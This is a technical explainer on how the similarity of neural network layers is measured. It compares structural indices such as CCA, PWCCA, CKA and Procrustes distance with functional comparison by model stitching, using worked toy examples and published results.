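# Functional and structural similarity of neural network representations, and how functional measures fail basic checks

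## What it means for two layers to be similar

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next. For example, a network might turn the pixel values of a photograph into ten scores, one for each kind of object it can identify. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and each comes from one unit, or neuron. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often want to know whether two layers, in the same network or in different ones, are similar. The literature defines similarity in two quite different ways, which can give different answers for the same pair of layers.

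A network *f* with *m* layers is a chain of functions, *f* = *f*ₘ ∘ … ∘ *f*₁, in which *f*₁ acts first. Layer *i*'s representation of *n* inputs is the matrix of its outputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A similarity index is any rule that takes two such matrices and returns a score for how alike they are.

One can also cut the chain after layer *i*. The first part then turns inputs into activations, and the last part turns activations into an answer. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) calls these the representation map and the task map. One can then compare the activations that two representation maps produce, either by looking at the activations alone or by testing what a task map can do with them.

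### Why compare layers

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights end with different weights, but they may still have reached the same solution. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) studied this question early on in *Convergent Learning* by training several networks and trying to match them, neuron to neuron or group to group. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, later named the two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces its own internal representations, which are incompatible with those of other runs. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. How well findings about one network apply to another depends partly on which scenario is closer to the truth.

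The question is still open, partly because the answer depends on the index. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks grow more alike as they become more capable, even when one handles images and the other text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two artefacts in the supporting scores. Many indices give wide layers a positive score even when the two representations are unrelated, and reporting the best match among all pairs of layers favours deep networks, which have more pairs. The paper corrected for both by comparing each score with scores computed after shuffling how inputs were paired across the two representations. The trend then largely disappeared for indices that compare overall geometry, but survived for indices that register only which inputs are near neighbours. *What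 Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that more capable networks group inputs in increasingly similar ways across the whole data set as well as among near neighbours, while the distances between inputs match much less closely.

A second reason to compare layers is to learn what the layers at each depth of a network contribute. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) made an image classifier deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth raised accuracy, but increasing it further lowered accuracy. In the version eight times as deep, more than half the layers had activations very similar to those of the last layer, which suggested that they contributed little. To check this, they trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations.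 Its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed what the similarity index had suggested.

### Form and use

Two layers can be similar in structure, meaning their representations look alike, or in function, meaning they do the same job in a network. Neither kind of similarity implies the other, just as a brass key and a plastic card may open the same hotel door, while two brass keys that look almost identical can open different doors.

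Structural similarity is how alike two layers' activations are in their geometry or statistics, such as whether the same pairs of images lie close together in both. Functional similarity is how well one layer's activations can replace another's in producing outputs. Csiszárik and colleagues phrase this as the question "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?" The usual test is model stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small fitted map.

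Two layers can have different activations and still lead to the same output. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which produce the activations (3, 1) for some input, and the next layer multiplies them by the weights (2, 5) and adds. The output is 2·3 + 5·1 = 11. Swapping the two neurons changes the activations to (1, 3), and swapping the weights to match gives (5, 2). The output is still 5·1 + 2·3 = 11. Rotating the original activations by a quarter turn gives (−1, 3), and rotating the original weights in the same way gives (−5, 2). The output is again (−5)·(−1) + 2·3 = 11. A number-by-number comparison would find the three layers different, even though the network gives the same output with each of them for any input.

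In general, if *X* is the representation and *W* the weights of the next layer, then for any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *X* by *XA* and *W* by *A*⁻¹*W* leaves everything downstream the same, because (*XA*)(*A*⁻¹*W*) = *XW*. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) illustrates this with a random walk through the weights of a two-layer linear network, during which the weights and hidden activations drift but the output doesn't change.

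Realistic networks allow less freedom because they apply nonlinear functions to each neuron separately between their linear steps. Reordering the neurons of an ordinary hidden layer is still harmless, but a rotation is harmless only where it can be undone before the next nonlinear function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) starts from the fact that many settings of the weights can still produce the same function, each with its own matrix of hidden activations. Large language models also have points where rotations are harmless, because the neighbouring weights can absorb a rotation of the hidden coordinates (Karasan, 2026, *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*).

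### A clash of vocabularies

Many papers, including that of Csiszárik et al., use "representational similarity" for what this report calls structural similarity. That label is a little unfortunate, because stitching also compares representations, but by their use. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) prefer "structural" in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. That word also has another meaning. You et al. contrast "relational structure" (which inputs are linked to which) with "metric geometry" (how far apart they are). Both are structural in the sense used here, since both concern only the activations.

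"Functional" is also ambiguous. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines 53 measures and divides them into representational and functional ones. Its functional measures compare the outputs of whole networks. The simplest is disagreement, the share of inputs on which two classifiers give different answers. Such comparisons are easy to interpret because each output has the same meaning in both networks. If the third score stands for "cat" in one network, it also stands for "cat" in the other. But two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, so low disagreement may reflect their accuracy more than any similarity between them.

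Agreement between outputs is best treated as separate from both structural and functional similarity between layers. It compares complete networks, and a high score does not show at what depth they are similar. Stitching is also scored from a network's outputs, which is why Klabunde and colleagues class it as a functional measure. But that network is a hybrid built to test one layer against another, so stitching compares layers.

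The survey also notes that if two networks give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step alone accounts for the difference. But networks with identical outputs can still have very different activations, as the toy network showed.

### Which differences count

Since a network has many equivalent descriptions, a sensible index has to ignore some differences between activations. An index is invariant to a kind of change if applying it to either representation never changes the score. Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds of invariance that recur in the literature. In the table, *R* is a representation, and distances and angles are between its rows, which correspond to inputs.

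| Change | What happens to the activations | Distances | Angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | The neurons change order | Kept | Kept |
| Orthogonal transformation, *RQ* | The whole cloud of points rotates or reflects | Kept | Kept |
| Isotropic scaling, *aR* | Every activation grows or shrinks by one factor | Scaled by *a* | Kept |
| Translation | Every row shifts by the same vector | Kept | Generally altered |
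| Invertible linear transformation, *RA* | The cloud may also stretch and shear | Generally altered | Generally altered |
| Affine transformation | A linear transformation followed by a shift | Generally altered | Generally altered |

Nearly everyone accepts the first row, invariance to permutation, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. They disagree about how many of the later rows to accept. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 for invariance to every invertible linear transformation, because the next layer can reverse any of them. Kornblith and colleagues replied that this discards too much, and their clearest argument is a theorem. Suppose we record the activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons on 500 images, and no image's activations are a linear combination of the others'. Some invertible matrix will then turn this representation into any other of the same size that also meets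 this condition. An index that is invariant to all such matrices must therefore give all these representations the same score against any third representation, whatever the layers have learned. This can happen in practice, since some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are training images.

Kornblith and colleagues recommend invariance only to orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling, because of how networks train. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Stretching the activations along some directions therefore changes what a network goes on to learn, even if a later layer could undo the stretch. The choice of index depends on whether one cares about what the next layer could do with the activations, as Raghu and colleagues do, or about how the activations affect training,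 as Kornblith and colleagues do.

Too little invariance is also a problem. Karasan examined parallel analysis, a procedure that estimates how many directions of variation in a set of activations stand out from noise. It compares the activation matrix with a copy in which each column has been shuffled separately. The columns depend on the choice of coordinates, so the estimate can too. Karasan rotated the hidden coordinates of five language models in ways that left their outputs unchanged. In one controlled comparison, the estimate changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. The estimate was used in deciding whether a text contained the evidence for an answer, and a median of 26% of those decisions changed across the experiments.

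Functional indices also require choosing which differences to ignore, but the choice is less visible. Stitching ignores any difference that the fitted map can undo, so the researcher sets the invariance by choosing which class of maps to allow.

### Judging an index without a ground truth

There is no ground truth for how similar two layers are. Kornblith and colleagues call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem, because it is unclear which aspects of a representation an index should capture. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that puts 24 structural indices through six tests, describes two ways around this difficulty. One is to check whether the scores track differences in what networks predict. The other is to construct cases where the right answer is hard to dispute and check whether an index's scores match it.

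Two checks of the constructed kind matter most for what follows. The first uses a single network, and an index should rate each layer as most similar to itself. The second uses two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starts. For each layer of the first network, the index should rate the layer at the same position in the second as the most similar. Kornblith and colleagues proposed this second check in 2019. Balogh and Jelasity use both and regard the first as the bare minimum for a similarity index. An index's score on each check is the percentage of layers that it matches correctly.

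The first check carries more weight than the second because it assumes nothing about what networks learn. Most structural indices pass it almost by construction, since a matrix is at distance zero from itself. A functional index can fail it, because its score depends on how well a network performs after a fitted map has altered the activations, and the usual way of fitting that map often leads to failure. The second check assumes that a layer's position determines its role. This is plausible, and Kornblith and colleagues offer some support for it. When they plotted test images along the two main directions of variation in the same layer of two twins, the plots looked much alike. But twins might distribute the same work differently across their layers, and then a mismatch would not mean the index was wrong. Passing both checks does not prove much either, since a rule that detected only a layer's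 depth would pass them perfectly.

Balogh and Jelasity ran the checks on two kinds of image classifier. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its own input, so information can also pass the block unchanged. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them through a stack of blocks, where the representation of each patch can include information from all the others. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten networks of each kind on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, using identical settings but different random starts. They then compared the activations at the end of each block. The residual networks had eight blocks and the transformers twelve, so random guessing would find the matching block about 12.5% of the time for residual networks and 8.3% for transformers. Most of the evidence on functional indices comes from image classifiers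 roughly like these, and how much of it holds for language models is a separate question.

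## Structural similarity: comparing the activations of two layers

A structural index uses only the two layers' activation matrices, *X* and *Y*. Each row of *X* must come from the same input as the corresponding row of *Y*, but the columns need not correspond, and one layer may be wider than the other. A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each image, which researchers usually flatten into one row. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that this loses information about position, so a flattened comparison cannot distinguish a coherent spatial layout from a scrambled one.

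Three indices are common in the literature: canonical correlation analysis (CCA), often in a projection-weighted form (PWCCA); linear centered kernel alignment (CKA); and orthogonal Procrustes distance. For all three, researchers normally subtract each column's mean first, so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs. Adding the same vector to every row of a representation therefore does not change the score.

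### A small example

Suppose two layers have two neurons each, and we record their activations on four inputs.

| Input | Activations in *A* | Activations in *B* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

*B* is *A* with the first neuron's activations tripled. In *A* each neuron accounts for half of the total variance, while in *B* the first accounts for 90%. Dividing *B*'s first column by three gives back *A*, so the two layers carry the same information, and a later layer could undo the difference with an affine map.

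All three indices can be computed from dot products between neurons. The dot product of two neurons is the product of their activations on each input, summed over all inputs. For the first neurons of *A* and *B*, it is 1·3 + (−1)·(−3) = 6. For the second neurons it is 2, and for the first neuron of one layer and the second of the other it is 0. These dot products are the entries of *A*ᵀ*B*, which is therefore diagonal with entries 6 and 2. Similarly, *A*ᵀ*A* has diagonal entries 2 and 2, and *B*ᵀ*B* has 18 and 2.

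### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a classical statistical method for relating two sets of measurements. It first finds a weighted sum of the neurons in *X* and a weighted sum of the neurons in *Y* that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, *ρ*₁. The next pair of sums, which gives *ρ*₂, is chosen the same way, except that each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer. This continues until there are as many pairs as neurons in the narrower layer. The output is the list of these correlations, each between 0 and 1.

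Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out how to get the whole list in one calculation. One rescales each layer so that its activations vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening, and then takes the singular values of the dot products between the two layers:

*ρ*₁, *ρ*₂, … = the singular values of (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ᐟ² *X*ᵀ*Y* (*Y*ᵀ*Y*)⁻¹ᐟ²

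A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. For a diagonal matrix with positive entries, they are those entries. In the example, the singular values, and so the canonical correlations, are 6/√(2·18) = 1 and 2/√(2·2) = 1, which makes *A* and *B* perfectly similar under CCA. Whitening removes any stretching or shearing, and centring removes any shift, so applying an invertible affine transformation to either layer leaves the canonical correlations unchanged.

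In 2017, Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, which discards the directions in which the activations vary least and then takes the mean of the correlations as a single score. Morcos and colleagues objected that a mean counts every direction equally, although networks don't rely on all of them. They compared a layer at various points in training with its final state and found many correlations still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. They also took the 100 directions that agreed best between an early point and the middle of training, and the 100 that agreed worst. Only the first group stayed stable through the rest of training, which suggested that the second was mostly noise.

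PWCCA therefore weights each correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for:

PWCCA(*X*, *Y*) = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*ρ*ᵢ / Σᵢ *α*ᵢ, with *α*ᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨*h*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ⟩|

Here *h*ᵢ is the *i*th weighted sum of *X*'s neurons (scaled to length 1), *x*ⱼ is the column of neuron *j*'s activations, and the angle brackets stand for a dot product. The score for *A* and *B* is still 1, since any weighted average of ones is 1.

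The weights come from *X* alone, so the score can change if the layers swap places. Let *C* be a third layer with columns (1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Its first neuron matches *B*'s first up to scale, and its second is uncorrelated with both of *B*'s. The canonical correlations between *B* and *C* are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. With *B* as *X*, PWCCA is 0.75, because most of *B*'s activity lies along the shared direction. With *C* as *X*, it is about 0.41.

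The weighting also makes PWCCA less invariant than plain CCA. An invertible affine transformation of *Y* still doesn't change the score, but a rotation of *X* can change the weights. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists PWCCA as sensitive even to the order of the neurons. That seems to be a mistake, because reordering the neurons only reorders the terms in the sum for *α*ᵢ.

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Networks trained on the true labels had more similar later layers than networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Wider networks were more similar to each other than narrow ones were. Across the pairs, the correlation between CCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggest that the distance could be used to predict accuracy without a validation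 set, but the networks differed in width, which may well have affected both the distance and the accuracy.

### Linear centered kernel alignment

CKA doesn't match neurons at all. It compares how the two layers relate the inputs to one another. The matrix *XX*ᵀ has one row and one column per input, and its entry for inputs *i* and *j* is the dot product of their activations. The entry is large if the two inputs produce strong activations in similar directions, and negative if the directions are opposed. CKA treats *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

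CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ⟨*XX*ᵀ, *YY*ᵀ⟩ / (‖*XX*ᵀ‖ ‖*YY*ᵀ‖) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The output lies between 0 and 1, with 1 for equivalent representations. The second form computes the same value from dot products between neurons, which is faster when there are fewer neurons than inputs.

In the example, *AA*ᵀ has eight nonzero entries, each 1 or −1. In *BB*ᵀ, the four that involve inputs 1 and 2 become 9 or −9, and the other four stay the same. The numerator is 4·9 + 4·1 = 40. The lengths of the lists are √8 and √328, and their product is about 51.2, so CKA is 40/51.2, or about 0.78.

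CKA ignores orthogonal transformations, such as rotations and reflections, because they leave every dot product between inputs unchanged. It also ignores isotropic scaling, because a factor that multiplies all of a layer's activations cancels in the ratio. Stretching the activations along only one direction does affect it. Kornblith and colleagues relate CKA to CCA by breaking each representation into its principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which it varies. The mean squared canonical correlation adds up the squared overlaps between the two layers' components, and CKA adds up the same overlaps weighted by how much variance each component has. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a nonlinear version of CKA, which replaces the dot product with a function that decreases as the distance between two inputs grows, and found similar results in most experiments.

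CKA is difficult to estimate from a limited sample. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator when only a sample of inputs and neurons is available. One source of bias is the diagonal of *XX*ᵀ, where each input is paired with itself. If two very wide layers produce unrelated noise, different inputs have dot products near zero, while each input has a large dot product with itself. Both matrices are then nearly diagonal, so CKA will be close to 1 even though the layers are unrelated.

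*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language-model representations, found that adding noise to a representation raised the standard CKA score, and so did shuffling which items corresponded. Its main results therefore use a debiased version that corrects for the limited number of inputs. Xiong and colleagues instead study the distance between the two centred matrices, without the division that makes CKA a cosine. The square of this distance does have an unbiased estimator, and they prove a bound on its error that doesn't worsen as the inputs become more complex.

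### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

The Procrustes method rotates or reflects one cloud of activations until it lies as close as possible to the other, and then measures the remaining gap:

*d*²(*X*, *Y*) = min ‖*Y* − *XQ*‖² over all orthogonal matrices *Q*

Expanding the square gives ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2 tr(*Y*ᵀ*XQ*), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on *Q*. If *X*ᵀ*Y* has the singular value decomposition *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, the best choice is *Q* = *UV*ᵀ, which turns the trace into the sum of the singular values. This sum is the nuclear norm, written here as nuc:

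*d*²(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2 nuc(*X*ᵀ*Y*)

The output is 0 for layers that match up to a rotation or reflection, and grows as they differ more. In the example, ‖*A*‖² = 4, ‖*B*‖² = 20 and the singular values of *A*ᵀ*B* are 6 and 2, so the result is 4 + 20 − 2·8 = 8. No rotation reduces this value, which comes entirely from inputs 1 and 2 lying two units farther from the origin in *B*.

Part of that 8 is because *B* is larger overall. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) likens Procrustes distance to the ordinary distance between two vectors, which depends on their lengths and the angle between them. To remove the effect of size, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first divide each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm. The result then lies between 0 and 2, and for *A* and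 *B* it is 2 − 2·8/(2·√20), or about 0.21.

These are squared distances, the form that Ding and colleagues report, as do Balogh and Jelasity. Klabunde and colleagues take the square root, which gives 2.83 before scaling and 0.46 after. Taking the root doesn't change which layer is nearest. The formula also works for layers of different widths, as Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance*. Padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros is equivalent.

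The square root has a further advantage. Williams and colleagues show that it is a true metric, so it obeys the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from one layer to another is never more than the distance via a third. One minus CKA can violate this inequality. For example, a one-neuron layer containing only *A*'s first column has a CKA of about 0.71 with *A*, and so does one containing only *A*'s second column, so each is at a distance of 0.29 from *A*. But CKA between these two layers is 0, which puts them at a distance of 1, more than 0.29 + 0.29. This makes it harder to sort many networks into clusters, since two layers can both be close to a third and still be far apart. Williams and colleagues turn the mean canonical correlation into a metric by converting it to an angle, and the same conversion works for CKA. In this example the angles are 45°, 45° and 90°, which just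 satisfy the inequality.

### Three scores for one pair

| Index | Changes it ignores | Score for *A* and *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible affine transformation of either layer | 1 (perfect) |
| PWCCA | Any invertible affine transformation of the second layer; reordering, scaling and shifts of the first | 1 (perfect) |
| Linear CKA | Orthogonal transformations, isotropic scaling, shifts | 0.78 (1 is perfect) |
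| Procrustes, squared | Orthogonal transformations, shifts | 8 (0 is perfect) |
| Procrustes, squared, unit norm | Orthogonal transformations, isotropic scaling, shifts | 0.21 (0 is perfect) |

An affine map turns *B* into *A* without error, so the indices disagree here only because they are invariant to different transformations. Raghu and colleagues' reasoning supports the score of 1, while Kornblith and colleagues' reasoning supports CKA or unit-norm Procrustes.

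CKA and unit-norm Procrustes ignore the same changes but respond differently to the size of a stretch. If we multiply *A*'s first column by ten instead of three, CKA falls only from 0.78 to 0.71, and no stretch of this column can push it below 0.707. Unit-norm Procrustes more than doubles, from 0.21 to 0.45. Ding and colleagues explain the difference with a similar case, in which two representations have the same main directions but vary along them by different amounts. Procrustes adds up the squared gaps between the singular values, whereas CKA depends on products of their squares, so the largest singular values dominate it. Ding and colleagues suggest that this is why CKA can miss changes that affect how well a network performs.

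### Why a layer always matches itself

The most basic check on a similarity index is whether it rates each layer in a network as most similar to itself. These three indices cannot fail this check, whatever the network has learned.

This holds for CKA because the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The numerator of CKA is the inner product of *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, treated as vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths, so the ratio never exceeds 1. When *Y* = *X*, the numerator and denominator are both ‖*XX*ᵀ‖², and the score is 1. The same argument covers the debiased version, whose numerator is also an inner product.

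Comparing a layer with itself gives a Procrustes distance of 0, the smallest possible, because setting *Q* to the identity matrix leaves a gap of ‖*X* − *X*‖ = 0. It also gives the maximum CCA score of 1, because a layer's activations correlate perfectly with themselves and no average of correlations, weighted or not, can exceed 1.

The proofs show that no other layer can score higher against a given layer than that layer scores against itself, though another layer can tie if it differs only by a change that the index ignores. CCA ties most easily, and would rate *B* just as similar to *A* as *A* is to itself. Consistent with the proofs, Balogh and Jelasity found that all three indices identified every layer correctly in this check.

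The proof depends on the division in CKA's formula. The numerator alone is, up to a constant, an older statistic called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). The numerator is 8 for *A* with itself and 40 for *A* with *B*, so under HSIC *B* would score as more similar to *A* than *A* is to itself, only because *B*'s activations are larger. So a structural index can also fail the check if something other than similarity can raise its score.

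### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a harder check in 2019. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initial weights. For each layer of each network, they found the most similar layer in each of the other nine networks and recorded how often it was at the same depth. They excluded the final layer of class scores, leaving nine candidate layers in each network, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

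They ran a similar test on ten Transformer encoders, networks that read a sentence and represent each word or word fragment in its context. The encoders were trained on English-to-German translation, and each had twelve sublayers. The researchers recorded activations at four points within each sublayer, so the table gives a range.

| Index | Convolutional networks | Transformer encoders |
|---|---|---|
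| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| SVCCA (mean) | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

Linear regression here means the share of one layer's variance that a linear fit from the other explains. HSIC, which the researchers tested only on the convolutional networks, scored 22.2%, so the division by lengths that turns HSIC into CKA made a large difference. Procrustes distance appears in an appendix to the paper but was not part of the test.

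The results in the first column did much to establish CKA as the standard index, and CKA beat the other indices by a wide margin on those networks. But on the Transformers in the second column, all the indices did far better than chance, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points.

Differences in layer width may explain much of the contrast. The Transformer's layers all had the same width, and the researchers compared them on 75,804 words and word fragments, far more than the number of neurons in a layer. The convolutional layers varied greatly in width once flattened, and a wider layer offers more directions in which to find a correlation. CCA could therefore favour wide layers whatever their depth, which would also explain why its score of 1.4% was well below chance. If so, the test on convolutional networks measured each index's robustness to differences in width as well as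 its ability to detect corresponding layers.

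## Functional similarity: joining part of one network to part of another

Structural indices cannot show whether a network could still work if one layer's activations were replaced with another's. Model stitching tests this by building a hybrid network and measuring its accuracy.

### The stitching procedure

Stitching joins the part of one trained network up to some layer, called the source, to the part of another trained network after some layer, called the receiver. A small map between them, the stitching layer, converts the source's activations into a form the receiver can take in. Both networks stay frozen, so only the stitching layer is trained.

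For an input *x*, let *s*(*x*) be the source's activations, *T* the stitching layer and *r* the receiver, which turns activations into an output. The stitched network computes *r*(*T*(*s*(*x*))). The receiver's own network computes *r*(*t*(*x*)), where *t*(*x*) is the target representation, meaning the activations the receiver gets from the layers before it in that network.

The usual score is relative accuracy:

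relative accuracy = accuracy of *r*(*T*(*s*(*x*))) / accuracy of *r*(*t*(*x*))

If the receiver's own network classifies 92% of test images correctly and the stitched network 90%, relative accuracy is about 98%. Bansal and colleagues instead report what they call the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the error of the receiver's own network. In this example, the penalty would be 2 percentage points.

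The stitching layer is usually affine, so it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a vector. In a convolutional network, each position in the grid of activations has a list of numbers (channels). The stitching layer applies the same affine map to the channels at every position, which is called a 1×1 convolution. For 64 channels on a 32×32 grid, this takes 64·64 + 64 = 4,160 parameters, whereas an affine map between the flattened grids would need about 4.3 billion. If the two grids differ in size, Balogh and Jelasity first resize the source grid. In a transformer, the stitching layer applies the same affine map to every token (an image patch or word fragment).

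### Why the stitching layer stays weak

A powerful enough stitching layer could do the receiver's task by itself. If the source only passed on the raw pixels and the stitching layer were itself a deep network, the hybrid might be very accurate, but we could learn nothing about the source from its accuracy.

Joining the networks without a map would be too strict a test, since two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would fail it. Retraining the receiver would make the test too lenient, because it could not distinguish learned features from random ones. When Bansal and colleagues froze the early layers of an untrained 164-layer network and retrained the later ones, the network could perform as well as one with trained early layers.

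An early layer of a good network usually scores worse than a late layer of a poor one on a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations. The early layer holds information that later layers still have to process, and a linear classifier cannot do that processing. Stitching avoids this problem because the receiver does the processing.

Changes that the map can undo don't affect the score. For example, adding 1,000 neurons of random noise to a layer would lower its CKA with the original but need not affect stitching, since the map can give those neurons zero weight. A 1×1 convolution cannot move information between positions, so scrambling the positions in a grid would generally lower relative accuracy, while linear CKA on flattened activations would stay the same.

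### Two ways to fit the map

Task loss matching trains the stitching layer to make the whole stitched network perform well:

minimise over *T* the average of *L*(*r*(*T*(*s*(*x*))), *y*)

Here *L* is a loss function, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the desired answer a low probability. Gradient descent changes only the stitching layer's weights, using gradients passed back from the loss through the frozen receiver.

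The desired answer *y* can be the true label, which trains the stitched network to solve the task, or the output of the receiver's own network, *r*(*t*(*x*)), which trains it to imitate that network, including its mistakes. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both and found that the results correlated very highly, so they mostly used the second.

Direct matching ignores the task and makes the transformed activations as close as possible to the target representation. If *X* holds the source's activations and *Y* the target representation, with one row per input, the problem is

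minimise over *M* ‖*XM* − *Y*‖

where *M* is the matrix of the stitching layer. Adding a column of ones to *X* lets the same matrix include the shift. This is ordinary least squares, and its solution is *M* = *X*⁺*Y*, where *X*⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of *X*. If no column of *X* is a linear combination of the others, *X*⁺ = (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ. Fitting requires no labels and no gradient descent, and the receiver plays no part until one measures accuracy. In convolutional networks each grid position supplies a row, so a few images go a long way. Balogh and Jelasity used 100.

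When some affine map reproduces the target exactly, as with layers *A* and *B* in the earlier example, direct matching finds it and relative accuracy is 100%. Otherwise, the best map can differ between the two objectives. Suppose the source and the target each have one neuron, and the receiver outputs "cat" if its input is above 1 and "dog" if not.

| Input | Correct answer | Source | Target | After direct matching | After a map that solves the task |
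|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | −2 |
| 2 | dog | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | cat | 2 | 2 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 4 | cat | 3 | 10 | 7.8 | 4 |

Least squares gives the map 3.2*s* − 1.8. Its squared gaps to the target add up to 16.8, the lowest possible total, but the receiver misclassifies the second input as a cat. With the map 2*s* − 2, the receiver classifies all four inputs correctly, although the squared gaps add up to 40. Direct matching fails because it penalizes any gap from the target's value of 10 on the fourth input, even though the receiver would classify that input correctly at any value above 1.

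The map 1000*s* − 1500 also gets all four right. Its activations range from −1,500 to 1,500, nothing like the target's, but task loss matching has no term that penalises this.

### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to test whether networks with quite different weights capture the same visual information. They called their hybrids "Franken-CNNs" (CNN stands for convolutional neural network). The receiver was the later part of AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers and a 43% error rate on test images from the ImageNet collection. The sources came from three similar networks, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs) and one on both.

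Without a fitted map, the hybrids misclassified over 99% of images. Lenc and Vedaldi then fitted the map by task loss matching on ImageNet labels. With the cut after the first convolutional layer, all three hybrids had the same 43% error as AlexNet. With the cut after the fifth, the error was 50% for the ImageNet source, 52% for the mixed source and 65% for the Places source, or relative accuracies of about 88%, 84% and 61%. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers hold generic descriptions of images and later layers are more specific to the task.

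They preferred the task loss because of a related experiment, in which they fitted maps to compensate for turning the input images upside down. From the third convolutional layer on, the task loss led to much better classification than regression onto the desired activations, even though regression reproduced those activations more closely.

This choice meant that their measure did not match their definition, under which two representations are equivalent if a map turns one into approximately the other. Task loss matching trains the map only to produce correct answers, and the toy example shows that a map can do this without coming near the target.

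### A directional score with no ceiling

In a longer 2018 article under the same title, Lenc and Vedaldi distinguished equivalence from a one-way relation called covering. One representation covers another if some map turns the first into approximately the second, and two representations are equivalent if each covers the other. A stitching score measures only one direction. Swapping the networks changes the source and the receiver and requires fitting a new map, so the score can be very different. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues on similar grounds that functional similarity requires a good stitching layer in each direction.

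Lenc and Vedaldi's longer article includes clear examples of asymmetry. They stitched the layers of a close relative of AlexNet to one another in every combination. Feeding a deep layer's activations back into an earlier point, so that the signal passed through some layers twice, tended to preserve accuracy, while skipping layers often reduced it substantially. They concluded that deep layers cover earlier ones but not the reverse. They also stitched layers to themselves, starting the stitching maps from random weights. A map that left the activations unchanged would have lost no accuracy, but the fitted maps lost some, which they attributed to the limits of the optimisation.

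Relative accuracy can also exceed 100%, since it compares the stitched network with the receiver's own network, and the stitched network may do better. This happened when Lenc and Vedaldi used VGG16, a deeper and more accurate network, as the source for AlexNet's later layers. The stitched network's error was 34.9%, compared with AlexNet's 42.5%, which gives a relative accuracy of about 113%. With AlexNet as the source and VGG16 as the receiver, the stitched network was almost always clearly worse than VGG16.

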